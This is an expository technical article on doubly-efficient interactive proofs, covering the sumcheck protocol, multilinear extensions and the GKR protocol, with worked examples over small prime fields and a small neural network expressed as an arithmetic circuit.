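# Doubly-efficient interactive proofs: certifying one computation and certifying all inputs

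## What does a doubly-efficient interactive proof prove, and to whom?

A doubly-efficient interactive proof lets a client check the output of a computation run by a server when the client lacks the resources to repeat it. The server answers a series of random questions about its work, and the client decides from the answers whether to accept the output. The proof is called doubly efficient because it limits the running time of both parties. The time the server takes to produce the proof must be polynomial in the time the computation takes, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that time. The client must finish in far less time than the computation takes. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced the idea in 2008.

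Clients of this kind are common. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, full version) gives the example of SETI@home, a project that searches for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence by sending pieces of radio-telescope recordings to volunteers' computers. A dishonest volunteer can report that a piece contains nothing of interest without having looked. Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) starts with a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and later asks the provider to run a program on it. A wrong answer might come from lost data, a hardware fault or malice, and the business can't tell which, so it needs a check that works whatever the cause.

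The *prover* does the computation and argues that its result is correct. The *verifier*, which is weaker, checks the argument without trusting the prover. Both know the function f and the input x, and the prover starts by announcing a value y that it claims equals f(x). The two then take turns sending messages. The verifier computes each of its messages from the conversation so far and random coin tosses, and at the end it accepts or rejects. The *honest prover* follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes for true claims, and its running time is the time needed to produce a proof. A cheating prover may follow any strategy.

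*Completeness* means that the honest prover convinces the verifier of every true claim. The *soundness error* is the highest probability that any cheating prover can get a false claim accepted. Textbook definitions require only that this error be at most 1/2 or 1/3, because repetition shrinks it quickly. If the verifier runs a protocol with error 1/2 independently k times and rejects unless every run succeeds, the error falls to 1/2^k. Cryptographic applications need an error of about 2^−128. The soundness error is calculated over the verifier's coin tosses for a fixed false claim. It differs from the probability that an accepted claim is false, which also depends on how often provers cheat.

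The coin tosses are essential because a prover that could predict every question could write an accepting conversation in advance, which would make the interaction pointless. For the same reason, the proof convinces only the verifier who tossed the coins. Thaler points out that a third person who is shown the transcript learns nothing without trusting that verifier, since someone could have composed the transcript with the questions already known.

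Cryptography can produce proofs that anyone may check, but usually with a weaker guarantee. An *argument* is a proof system that is sound only against cheating provers with bounded computing power, typically those that run in polynomial time. Convincing arguments for false claims may exist, but finding one would require something like breaking a cryptosystem. An interactive proof in the strict sense is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, distinguishes limits on the honest prover's running time from limits on the cheating prover's. Of these two limits, double efficiency imposes only the first, which makes a result stronger because the proof takes less computation to produce. Limiting the cheating prover would weaken the result, because soundness would then depend on an assumption about that prover's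 computing power.

### A neural network as an arithmetic circuit

The protocols work on computations over a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The standard example is the integers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. Division works because every number except 0 has an inverse. With p = 5, 3 × 2 leaves remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 2, and 4/3 equals 3. Numbers in this field stay below p, which keeps messages short. As in school algebra, two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most n, take the same value at no more than n points. A verifier that compares them at a random point from a large field will therefore almost always detect that they differ.

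An *arithmetic circuit* is a computation written as layers of additions and multiplications over a finite field. Each operation is a gate, which takes its two operands from the layer before. The *size* of the circuit is the number of gates, which measures the total work. The *depth* is the number of layers, which measures how long the work would take on a machine with enough processors to evaluate all the gates in a layer at once.

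A neural network with fixed weights fits this description well. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple activation function to the sum. After training, the weights are constants and only the input x varies. Weights with fractional parts have to be scaled up and rounded to integers, and p has to be large enough that no intermediate value wraps around modulo p.

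Take a network N with three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons whose activation is squaring:

- a = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃
- b = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃
- N(x) = a² + b²

This is a circuit over the field with p = 101, where −1 is 100. It has ten arithmetic gates in five layers, plus three gates that only carry a value forward to the layer where it is next used. On the input (1, 1, 0), the neurons give a = 1 and b = 2, and the output is 5. Most networks used in practice have activations other than squaring. A common one replaces negative numbers with 0, which takes many more gates to express through additions and multiplications.

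### From unlimited provers to polynomial ones

The history of these proofs involves four classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

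Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) illustrate NP with graph colouring in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. A prover can show that three colours suffice to colour the points of a graph, with no two linked points alike, by exhibiting such a colouring. Showing that no such colouring exists is a coNP problem, and the prover has nothing obvious to exhibit.

In 1985 Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, let the verifier toss coins and ask the prover questions. Babai called the prover Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but is not trusted, and the verifier Arthur, who can use randomness but runs in polynomial time. Lund and colleagues recall that researchers at first generally believed that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, was not much larger than NP and did not contain the hardest problems in coNP.

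Results announced largely by e-mail overturned that belief within a month, according to Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced a protocol for the permanent of a matrix, using several provers who could not communicate with each other. (The permanent is the determinant without its minus signs, and is far harder to compute.) On 13 December Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced a protocol with a single prover, which showed that IP contains all of coNP and much more. On 26 December Adi Shamir sent a message with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the claims a polynomial-time verifier can check with randomness and interaction are exactly those an algorithm can decide in polynomial space.

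The verifier in these protocols is fast, but the honest prover is slow. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the running times for a computation that uses S bits of memory on an input of length n. The verifier's time is polynomial in S and n, while the prover needs about 2^(S log S) steps or more. For a hundred bits of memory, leaving constants aside, that is around 10^200 steps. Researchers accepted this at the time because they were asking what a verifier could learn from a prover with unlimited computing power.

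The same protocols require too much work from the prover even on easier problems. A computation that halts and uses memory only logarithmic in its input length n finishes in polynomial time, so an ordinary computer can often run it. Yet Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the earlier protocols still require a prover whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, which Thaler puts at roughly n^(log n). A server could therefore run the computation but be unable to prove that it had done so.

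"Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles" (2008), which borrows J. K. Rowling's word for people without magic, requires the honest prover to run in polynomial time. It gives such a protocol, now known as GKR after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, for computations that a circuit of small depth can carry out. It also gives the prover no secret information about the input. Provers in cryptography often depend on a secret, such as the factors of a large number, which they may know because they generated the problem themselves. A server working for a client receives its input from outside, so it must construct the proof from the input alone.

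Goldreich defines a doubly-efficient interactive proof as one in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in almost linear time. "Almost linear" can mean n multiplied by a power of log n or, more loosely, n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Chen and colleagues use a broader definition, which also covers computations that take more than polynomial time. It requires the prover's time to be polynomial in the computation's time T, and the verifier's time to be significantly less than T.

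The prover is limited to polynomial time so that it can be run in practice. This limit alone makes the proof seem pointless, because if the prover and verifier both run in polynomial time, anyone with polynomial time can simulate them and learn the answer without a server. A verifier with as much time as the original computation takes can simply compute f(x) and compare the result with y, with no soundness error. Only a verifier that runs much faster than the computation benefits from the interaction.

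Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 check for matrix multiplication, which Thaler presents as a first example of a probabilistic proof, shows how such a gain is possible. A server multiplies two n-by-n matrices A and B over a finite field and returns a matrix C. The client picks a random field element r, forms the vector v = (1, r, r², …, r^(n−1)), and tests whether Cv equals A(Bv). This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications, while the schoolbook method of computing AB takes n³. For n = 1,000, the check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

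If C is correct, the test always passes. If C is wrong, some row of C differs from the same row of the true product. The two rows, read as lists of coefficients, are different polynomials in r of degree at most n − 1, so they agree for at most n − 1 values of r. The soundness error is therefore at most (n − 1)/p. With n = 1,000 and p = 2^61 − 1, which is prime, this is less than one in a million billion. The server does only the multiplication it was asked for, and the client does little more than read the matrices.

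Here the answer is its own proof, so no interaction is needed. Few computations have this property. Goldwasser and colleagues mention volunteers who search for very large primes, and note that the methods then available for verifying the output of a deterministic primality test were not much faster than running the test. They wanted a protocol that would work for a broad class of computations, whether or not somebody had found a clever check for each one.

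### One run and every input

All of these protocols establish that an agreed function, applied to a particular input, gives a particular output, but not that the function is the right one. If a program has a bug, an honest prover will prove that the buggy program produced its output. Similarly, a proof for a neural network shows that the network, with its given weights, computed a particular answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

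A client might want to know something more general about the network, for example that no permitted input produces an output above some threshold. The table compares the two kinds of claim for the network N described above, treating its outputs as ordinary integers from 0 to 100.

| | Single-run claim | Universal claim |
|---|---|---|
| General form | Network N on input x outputs y | For every input x in a given set, N(x) has property P |
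| For the three-input network | N(1, 1, 0) = 5 | For every x in {0, 1}³, N(x) is at most 10 |

Both claims about the small network are true. They concern the same weights and the same few gates, and their wording differs by little more than "for every". The rest of the text is about the difference between them.

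## How can a few messages check a sum over exponentially many terms?

Freivalds's check catches a wrong matrix product because two different polynomials rarely take the same value at a random point. *Sumcheck*, the core of the protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced in December 1989, uses the same fact to check a sum. The prover claims a total for the values of an n-variable polynomial g over all 2^n ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. With n = 30, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier checks it in 30 short rounds and needs the value of g at only one point. GKR runs sumcheck once for each layer of a circuit. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, argues that the fastest provers for short non-interactive proofs also depend on it.

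### Why different polynomials rarely agree

Two different polynomials in one variable t, each of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points because their difference has at most d roots. Each root r contributes a factor t − r, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d can have at most d such factors.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. The *total degree* of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ has total degree 2. Let p be a nonzero polynomial of total degree at most d over a field F with |F| elements. At a uniformly random point, p is 0 with probability at most d/|F|.

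Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* proves this by induction on the number of variables. The proof groups the terms of p by powers of the last variable, xₙ, so the coefficient of each power is a polynomial in the other variables. Let k be the highest power with a nonzero coefficient. That coefficient has total degree at most d − k, so random values for the other variables make it 0 with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. If it is not 0, p becomes a polynomial of degree k in xₙ alone, and a random xₙ is one of its roots with probability at most k/|F|. The two bounds add up to d/|F|.

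The bound can be nearly exact. Over the integers modulo 97, the polynomial x₁x₂ is 0 whenever either variable is 0, which happens at 193 of the 9,409 points. The lemma's upper limit is 194. The number of variables does not appear in the bound on the fraction of points that are zeros, and this bound shrinks as the field grows.

### One variable per round

The prover begins by announcing a total, c₀. The verifier knows an upper bound d on the degree of g in each variable. In round i, random values r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁ have already replaced the first i − 1 variables, and the two parties do the following:

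1. The prover replaces xᵢ by t, adds up g over all 0/1 values of the later variables, and sends the resulting polynomial sᵢ(t).
2. The verifier checks that sᵢ has degree at most d and that sᵢ(0) + sᵢ(1) equals the current claim, cᵢ₋₁.
3. The verifier picks a random field element rᵢ and sends it to the prover. The new claim is cᵢ = sᵢ(rᵢ).

After n rounds no variables are left to sum over. The verifier obtains g(r₁, …, rₙ) and accepts if it equals cₙ.

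Let g = x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ over the integers modulo 97. Each term is nonzero at two of the eight 0/1 points, where the first term equals 1 and the second equals 2, so the sum of g over all eight points is 2·1 + 2·2 = 6.

In round 1 the prover adds g(t, 0, 0) = 0, g(t, 0, 1) = 0, g(t, 1, 0) = t and g(t, 1, 1) = t + 2, and sends the result, 2t + 2. At t = 0 this polynomial gives the half of the sum with x₁ = 0, and at t = 1 it gives the other half. The verifier checks that 2 + 4 = 6, then picks r₁ = 5, where the polynomial equals 12. The prover now has to show that the four values of g(5, x₂, x₃) add up to 12.

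In round 2 the prover adds g(5, t, 0) = 5t and g(5, t, 1) = 7t and sends the sum, 12t. The verifier checks that 0 + 12 = 12 and picks r₂ = 7, which makes the new claim 84. In round 3 only x₃ is left, so the prover sends g(5, 7, t) = 35 + 14t. The verifier checks that 35 + 49 = 84 and picks r₃ = 10. The last claim is 175, which is 78 modulo 97.

The verifier now computes g(5, 7, 10) = 5·7 + 2·7·10 = 175, which is again 78 modulo 97, and accepts. It has evaluated g once, at a point that is not one of the eight points in the sum.

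### A prover that claims 7

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. It cannot send the honest polynomial 2t + 2 in the first round, because the values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 4, which do not sum to 7. It must send another polynomial of degree at most 1, and its best option is one that agrees with the honest polynomial at some point. It can keep the constant term 2 and change the slope so that the values at 0 and 1 sum to 7. The table shows this strategy with the same random values as before and all numbers modulo 97.

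| Round | False claim | Honest polynomial | Cheating polynomial | Random value | Honest result | Cheating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 + 2t | 2 + 3t | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 12t | 17t | 7 | 84 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 35 + 14t | 35 + 49t | 10 | 78 | 40 |

The cheating prover passes the check in every round but fails at the end, when the verifier computes g(5, 7, 10) and gets 78 instead of 40. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) have a similar example modulo 7, in which only the final evaluation exposes a false polynomial.

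In each row, the two polynomials agree only at t = 0. If the verifier picks 0 in some round, the false claim becomes a true one, and the prover can answer honestly from then on. The verifier picks 0 in at least one of the three rounds with probability 1 − (96/97)³, or about 3.06%.

No strategy can do much better. If the current claim is false, the honest polynomial fails the verifier's check, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum. The prover must therefore send a different polynomial of degree at most d. The two polynomials agree at no more than d points, so the next claim is true with probability at most d/|F|. If every claim is false, the last claimed value differs from g(r₁, …, rₙ) and the verifier rejects. A cheating prover therefore succeeds only if a false claim is followed by a true one in some round, which happens with probability at most nd/|F| over the n rounds.

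In the example n = 3 and d = 1, so the soundness error is at most 3/97, or about 3.09%. This bound comes from counting the points where polynomials agree, so it holds however much computing power the prover has. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) builds on a formal version of this argument in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

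The argument fails without the degree check. Modulo 97, a polynomial of degree at most 96 can take any list of 97 values. Without a limit on the degree, the prover could send one that equals 3 at t = 0 and 2t + 2 everywhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total, 7, and the next claim is true unless r₁ is 0, so the verifier would accept the false total with probability at least 96/97.

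The verifier must also keep each random value secret until it has received the prover's polynomial for that round. A prover that knew in advance that r₁ would be 5 could send 78 + 45t. This polynomial has degree 1, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7 modulo 97, and at t = 5 it gives the honest value, 12.

The verifier must also choose its challenges from the whole field. If it chose only between 0 and 1, the strategy in the table would succeed with probability 1/2 in each round, and with probability 7/8 over three rounds.

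An error of 3% is too large for most purposes, but a bigger field reduces it with little extra computation. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, worked modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, which still allows fast arithmetic on ordinary processors. With this prime, the bound for the example falls from 3/97 to about 1.3 × 10^−18. For a polynomial with 30 variables and degree 2 in each, it is 60/(2^61 − 1), or about 2.6 × 10^−17. Each new variable doubles the number of terms in the sum but adds only d/|F| to the error bound.

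Non-interactive proofs need larger fields, because a cheating prover can try many conversations in private until one works. Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)*, put the minimum at 128 bits and note that many systems use 256. One multiplication in a 256-bit field takes 40 to 100 processor cycles. Some systems reduce this work by keeping their data in a small field and drawing only the random values from a larger field that contains it. Kim analyses one with data in a 31-bit field and random values from a field of about 2^124 elements.

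The field must also be large enough that the total doesn't wrap around. Modulo 97, for example, claiming a total of 103 is the same as claiming a total of 6.

### What the verifier and the prover pay

In each round, the verifier evaluates one short polynomial at 0, at 1 and at a random value. For a fixed degree, its total work is proportional to n, plus one evaluation of g. The prover sends at most d + 1 field elements per round and the verifier sends one. With 30 variables, degree 2 and the prime 2^61 − 1, the conversation takes less than a kilobyte. Dao and colleagues save one element per round by having the prover leave out sᵢ(0), which the verifier can compute by subtracting sᵢ(1) from the current claim.

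Evaluating g can be the verifier's most demanding step. As Thaler points out, the verifier doesn't need to know g during the rounds, only its degree bounds, and at the end it needs the value of g at one random point. If g has a short formula, as in the example, the verifier can compute this value directly. If g represents a large body of data, the verifier has to process the data or get the value in some other way. In GKR, the prover supplies the value and another sumcheck is used to check it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the protocol to language model training, makes the general point that sumcheck reduces a claim to a smaller one, which must still be checked by other means.

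Cormode and colleagues consider a retailer that sends its transactions to a cloud provider one at a time and cannot store them all. The retailer might later ask the provider to count how often each item occurs and add up the squares of those counts. The retailer can choose its random point before sending any data and update a running total with each transaction. By the end of the upload, it has the value it needs for the final check, having stored little more than the random point and the total.

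The prover has much more to do, since it must account for all 2^n points in round 1, half as many in round 2, and so on. For a fixed degree, Thaler puts the total at a constant multiple of 2^n evaluations of g. If the prover already has a table of g's values at the 0/1 points, it can often avoid evaluating g from scratch. In the example, the eight values in order from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) are 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 3. Since g has degree 1 in x₁, its value at x₁ = 5 is −4 times its value at x₁ = 0 plus 5 times its value at x₁ = 1. Applying this formula to the two halves of the table gives 0, 0, 5 and 7, which add up to 12, the claim after round 1. The same step with r₂ = 7 leaves 35 and 49, and with r₃ = 10 it leaves 78. The tables have 8, 4, 2 and 1 entries, so their combined length is less than twice that of the first.

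The method also works when g is a product of several polynomials of degree 1 in each variable, with one table for each factor. Dao and colleagues reduce the number of multiplications this takes, for example from 992M to 190M with 32 factors, where M = 2^n is the number of terms. Memory remains a problem, because the tables can have billions of entries and methods that store less take longer. In Jolt, a system that proves that computer programs ran correctly, sumcheck takes 65 to 70% of the prover's time on runs of about a billion processor cycles.

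Whether this is a lot of work depends on where the 2^n values come from. In the retailer's case, they are the entries in the table of item counts, and with a million items n is about 20. The cloud provider has to go through the whole table to answer the retailer's question anyway, and proving the answer multiplies that work by a modest factor.

A short logical formula can describe a huge table. A formula built from AND, OR and NOT can have 100 true/false variables but only a few hundred operations. The prover claims that a certain number of assignments make the formula true. To check this, both parties turn the formula into a polynomial by replacing "y AND z" with yz, "NOT y" with 1 − y, and "y OR z" with y + z − yz. The polynomial equals 1 at every assignment that makes the formula true and 0 at the others, so its sum over all 0/1 points is the number of assignments that make the formula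 true. Katz works modulo a prime above 2^n, where n is the number of variables, so that this count cannot wrap around.

For a formula with n variables and S operations, Thaler shows that the verifier's time is proportional to n + S and the prover's is at most proportional to S² × 2^n. With 100 variables, the verifier needs perhaps a few thousand steps, while the prover must add about 10^30 terms. The same protocol would let a verifier check a sum over all of a neural network's inputs, if a prover could compute the sum.

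## How does the GKR protocol check one run of a circuit?

Sumcheck ends with a value that the verifier has to get in some other way. When the sum runs over the gates of a circuit, that value depends on gate values that the verifier hasn't computed. GKR therefore works through the circuit from the output back to the input. Each run of sumcheck replaces a claim about one layer with a claim about the layer that feeds it. The last claim is about the input, so the verifier can check it without the prover.

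### Following one random path

The lecture notes *The GKR Protocol* (Kalai, 2025) and *Computational Efficiency and Delegation* (Vasudevan, 2021) both start with a much simpler protocol that also works backwards from the output. The prover announces the output and the values of the two gates that feed the output gate. The verifier checks that these two values combine to give the output, picks one of them at random, and asks for the two values that feed it. It repeats this until it reaches an input, which it compares with its own copy. The honest prover only has to evaluate the circuit, and the verifier does a small, fixed amount of work per layer.

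The verifier can miss a false value that isn't on the path it takes. Consider a circuit that computes (3·2) + (1·4) = 10, and a prover that claims 11. The prover reports the two products as 6 and 5. If the verifier asks about the 5, the prover reports its inputs as 1 and 5. The arithmetic is right at every gate, so the verifier can detect the lie only by checking the input reported as 5, which is actually 4. It reaches that input only if it picks the second product and then the second factor, which happens with probability 1/4. It therefore accepts the false output with probability 3/4.

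The soundness error is larger for deeper circuits. In a circuit of additions, the prover can add 1 to the output, pass the extra 1 down a single path and report true values everywhere else. If the circuit has depth d, the verifier follows that path with probability 2^−d, so the soundness error is 1 − 2^−d. Repeating the check doesn't solve this. With d = 30, about a billion independent runs would catch the prover only about 63% of the time. A full binary tree of that depth has about a billion gates, so the verifier could evaluate the whole circuit with less work.

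Kalai compares this to a version of sumcheck where the verifier picks its challenges only from 0 and 1. In standard sumcheck, the verifier avoids the problem by drawing challenges from the whole field. GKR lets the verifier do the same for a circuit by turning the values in each layer into a polynomial.

### Turning a layer into a polynomial

Suppose a layer has 2^s gates, including any dummy gates needed to reach a power of two. Each gate has an s-bit label, so the gate values form a table with one entry for each s-bit string. The *multilinear extension* of the table is the unique polynomial in s variables that has degree at most one in each variable and agrees with the table at every 0/1 point.

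In the example, the middle layer has the value 6 at label 0 and the value 4 at label 1. Its extension is V₁(z) = 6(1 − z) + 4z = 6 − 2z. The inputs 3, 2, 1 and 4 have the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their extension is

V₂(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y + x(1 − y) + 4xy = 3 − 2x − y + 4xy.

Before simplification, each term is a table entry multiplied by a polynomial that equals 1 at that entry's label and 0 at every other label. The same method works for a table of any size.

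Kalai proves by induction that no other multilinear polynomial fits the table. If two multilinear polynomials fit it, their difference D would be 0 at every 0/1 point. D can be written as A + xₛB, where xₛ is the last variable and neither A nor B contains it. Setting xₛ to 0 shows that A is 0 at every 0/1 point, and setting it to 1 then shows the same for B. A and B have one variable fewer than D, so by the induction hypothesis both are the zero polynomial, and so is D. The induction starts with a single variable, where a + bx can be 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1 only if a and b are both 0.

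An error in one entry of the table changes the extension at almost every point. If the input 4 becomes 5, V₂ changes by xy, so a verifier that compares the two extensions at one random point modulo 97 detects the difference about 98% of the time. For tables with 2^s entries over a field F, the chance of missing a difference is at most s/|F| by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

### One equation per layer

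The verifier also needs a description of how the gates connect. Number the layers from 0 for the output to d for the input. The *wiring predicates* of layer i are two functions of three gate labels. The function addᵢ(a, b, c) equals 1 if gate a in layer i adds the values of gates b and c in layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. The function multᵢ(a, b, c) does the same for multiplication. In the example, mult₁ equals 1 for only two of the 32 combinations of labels: gate 0 with inputs 00 and 01, and gate 1 with inputs 10 and 11.

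The wiring predicates are tables of zeros and ones, so they have multilinear extensions too. Using the same names for the extensions, and writing Vᵢ for the extension of the values in layer i, the layers are related by

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) · Vᵢ₊₁(c) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of 0/1 labels b and c in layer i + 1.

When z is the label of a gate, only one pair (b, c) makes a wiring predicate nonzero, and the term for that pair is the sum or product that the gate computes. Both sides therefore agree at every 0/1 point. On the right-hand side, z appears only in the wiring predicates, so both sides have degree at most one in each variable of z. Since the multilinear extension is unique, they agree at every point over the field.

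The protocol uses sumcheck at this step because the value of Vᵢ at any point, even one that is not a gate label, is the sum of a low-degree polynomial over 0/1 points.

### From one layer to the next

The reduction for layer i starts with a claim that Vᵢ(z) = v, for some point z. If layer i + 1 has 2^s gates, it goes as follows:

1. The two parties run sumcheck on the layer's equation, with v as the claimed total. The labels b and c have s variables each, so this takes 2s rounds. The verifier's random values form two points, b* and c*.
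2. To finish sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of the expression in square brackets at (b*, c*). It evaluates the wiring predicates itself and asks the prover for Vᵢ₊₁(b*) and Vᵢ₊₁(c*). It then checks that these values produce the last claim of the sumcheck.
3. The prover has now made two claims about layer i + 1. Let ℓ(t) be the line with ℓ(0) = b* and ℓ(1) = c*. The prover sends a polynomial q(t), which should equal Vᵢ₊₁(ℓ(t)). The verifier checks that q has degree at most s and that q(0) and q(1) are the two values the prover gave.
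4. The verifier picks a random t. The new claim is that Vᵢ₊₁(ℓ(t)) = q(t).

The line lets each reduction start and end with a single claim. Otherwise, the number of claims would double at every layer and reach 2^d at the input. If either of the prover's two values is false, q differs from the true polynomial along the line, and the two polynomials agree for at most s values of t.

Other methods also keep the number of claims down. Kalai's notes keep two claims throughout and run a sumcheck for each with the same random values, so both end at the same pair of points. *Libra* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a method by Alessandro Chiesa and colleagues, in which the verifier multiplies the two claims by random numbers α and β and adds them. One sumcheck then covers the combined claim, and the prover doesn't have to send a polynomial q. If at least one of the two claims is false, the combined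 claim is true with probability 1/|F|.

After d reductions, the remaining claim is that the input's extension has a particular value at one point. The verifier knows the input, so it evaluates the extension there and accepts if the value matches. The point depends only on the verifier's random choices, so a verifier that can't store the input can compute this value during the upload, as the retailer did with its transactions. From one reduction to the next, it has to remember only the current layer, point and claimed value.

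### The circuit (3·2) + (1·4), step by step

All numbers here are modulo 97, so −4 is the same as 93, but the signed integers are easier to follow.

The output gate is the only gate in its layer, so there is nothing to sum. The prover claims that the output is 10 and gives the two values that feed it, V₁(0) = 6 and V₁(1) = 4. The verifier checks that they add up to 10. The line through the points 0 and 1 is t itself, and the two values determine that the polynomial along it is 6 − 2t. The verifier picks t = 5, so the new claim is that V₁(5) = −4, although no gate has the label 5.

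For the next layer, the general equation would sum over four variables, two for each input label. A tree-shaped circuit allows something shorter, because gate b always takes its inputs from labels (b, 0) and (b, 1). Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, sums over b alone:

V₁(z) = Σ β(z, b) · V₂(b, 0) · V₂(b, 1), where β(z, b) = (1 − z)(1 − b) + zb.

The factor β(z, b) is 1 when z and b are the same bit and 0 when they are different bits. At z = 5 it equals 9b − 4. The other two factors are V₂(b, 0) = 3 − 2b and V₂(b, 1) = 2 + 2b, so the claim becomes a sum over b = 0 and b = 1 of

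h(b) = (9b − 4)(3 − 2b)(2 + 2b).

The two terms are h(0) = −24 and h(1) = 20, which add up to −4, as claimed. Sumcheck takes one round because there is only one variable. The prover sends h(t) = −36t³ + 34t² + 46t − 24, and the verifier checks its degree and that h(0) + h(1) = −4. The verifier then picks t = 2, where h equals −84, or 13 modulo 97.

The verifier can compute β(5, 2) = 14 without help. It asks the prover for the other two factors and receives V₂(2, 0) = −1 and V₂(2, 1) = 6. The product 14 · (−1) · 6 is −84, so this check succeeds as well.

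The points (2, 0) and (2, 1) lie on the line (2, t), where V₂ equals −1 + 7t. The verifier picks t = 3, which gives the claim V₂(2, 3) = 20. This is a claim about the inputs 3, 2, 1 and 4, so the verifier checks it by putting x = 2 and y = 3 into 3 − 2x − y + 4xy. The result is 3 − 4 − 3 + 24 = 20, which matches the claim, so the verifier accepts.

The prover that claims 11 now does much worse than it did against the random path. Suppose it again reports the products as 6 and 5, which makes the polynomial along the first line 6 − t. At t = 5 this gives 1, but the true value is −4. To support the false claim, the prover sends h(t) + 5t in the sumcheck, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. At t = 2 it needs two factors whose product with 14 matches its claim, and it chooses −1 and 33. The table shows the values for both provers, with all numbers modulo 97.

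| Value | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 11 |
| V₁(5) | 93 | 1 |
| Sumcheck polynomial at 2 | 13 | 23 |
| V₂(2, 0) | 96 | 96 |
| V₂(2, 1) | 6 | 33 |
| V₂(2, 3) | 20 | 4 |

The cheating prover passes every check except the last, when the verifier computes 20 from its own inputs and the claim is 4. It could have escaped detection only if one of the random values had turned a false claim into a true one. The polynomial along each of the two lines has degree 1, and the sumcheck polynomial has degree 3, so the soundness error for any prover strategy is at most (1 + 3 + 1)/97, or about 5.2%. Replacing 97 with the prime 2^61 − 1 lowers this bound to about 2 × 10^−18. The random path has an error of 75% on the same circuit with either prime.

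### What the theorem promises

The errors of the layers add up, but the total grows slowly with the size of the circuit. In the general form of the protocol, the sumcheck for a layer has 2s variables of degree 2 and adds at most 4s/|F| to the error, and the line adds at most s/|F|. For a circuit of size S and depth d, Vasudevan bounds the soundness error by a constant times (d log S)/|F|.

For a circuit with 100 layers of 2^20 gates each (about 105 million gates in all) and the prime 2^61 − 1, the soundness error is at most 10,000/2^61, or about 4 × 10^−15. For each layer, the prover sends three numbers in each of the 40 sumcheck rounds and 21 more for the line. Over 100 layers, that is 14,100 numbers, or about 113 kilobytes.

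Goldwasser and colleagues state their theorem for yes-or-no problems that a family of circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input length n. The circuits have size S and depth d, and they must be *log-space uniform*, which means that a single program can write out the circuit for any n using an amount of memory proportional to log S. Every such problem has an interactive proof with these properties:

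- The honest prover runs in time polynomial in S.
- The verifier runs in time n · poly(d, log S), meaning n times a polynomial in d and log S, and uses memory proportional to log S.
- The parties exchange d · polylog(S) bits, meaning d times a power of log S.
- The honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim, and the soundness error is at most 1/2.

Kalai's notes give a slightly better bound on the verifier's time, in which the two parts of its work are added rather than multiplied. The verifier takes almost linear time in n to evaluate the input's extension, plus d · polylog(S) time to interact with the prover. If the circuit has many outputs, the prover first sends all of them, and the verifier evaluates the extension of that list at a random point to get the first claim.

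Earlier protocols turned an entire computation into a single algebraic expression, and the prover had to work with all of it at once. Goldwasser and colleagues attribute their prover's savings to handling one layer at a time. In related proof systems, the verifier can assume that the prover has fixed an encoding of the whole computation in advance. The GKR verifier can't assume this, and the prover could change what it says about a layer, so the protocol makes the prover use the next layer to prove each value it gives.

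### Why the circuit must be uniform and shallow

The verifier must evaluate the wiring predicates at a random point in every layer. If the wiring follows no pattern, this requires reading the whole circuit, which takes as long as evaluating it. In the worked example, every gate b takes its inputs from (b, 0) and (b, 1). The same rule describes a tree with a billion inputs, and evaluating β for 30-bit labels means multiplying only 30 small factors.

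Log-space uniformity is a much weaker requirement than such a simple rule, so Goldwasser and colleagues handle it in two stages. They first consider computations that use only logarithmic memory. Such a computation has a limited number of possible states, and a circuit can determine whether the computation reaches the accepting state by repeatedly squaring the matrix that records which state can follow which. The wiring of these circuits is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate the predicates quickly.

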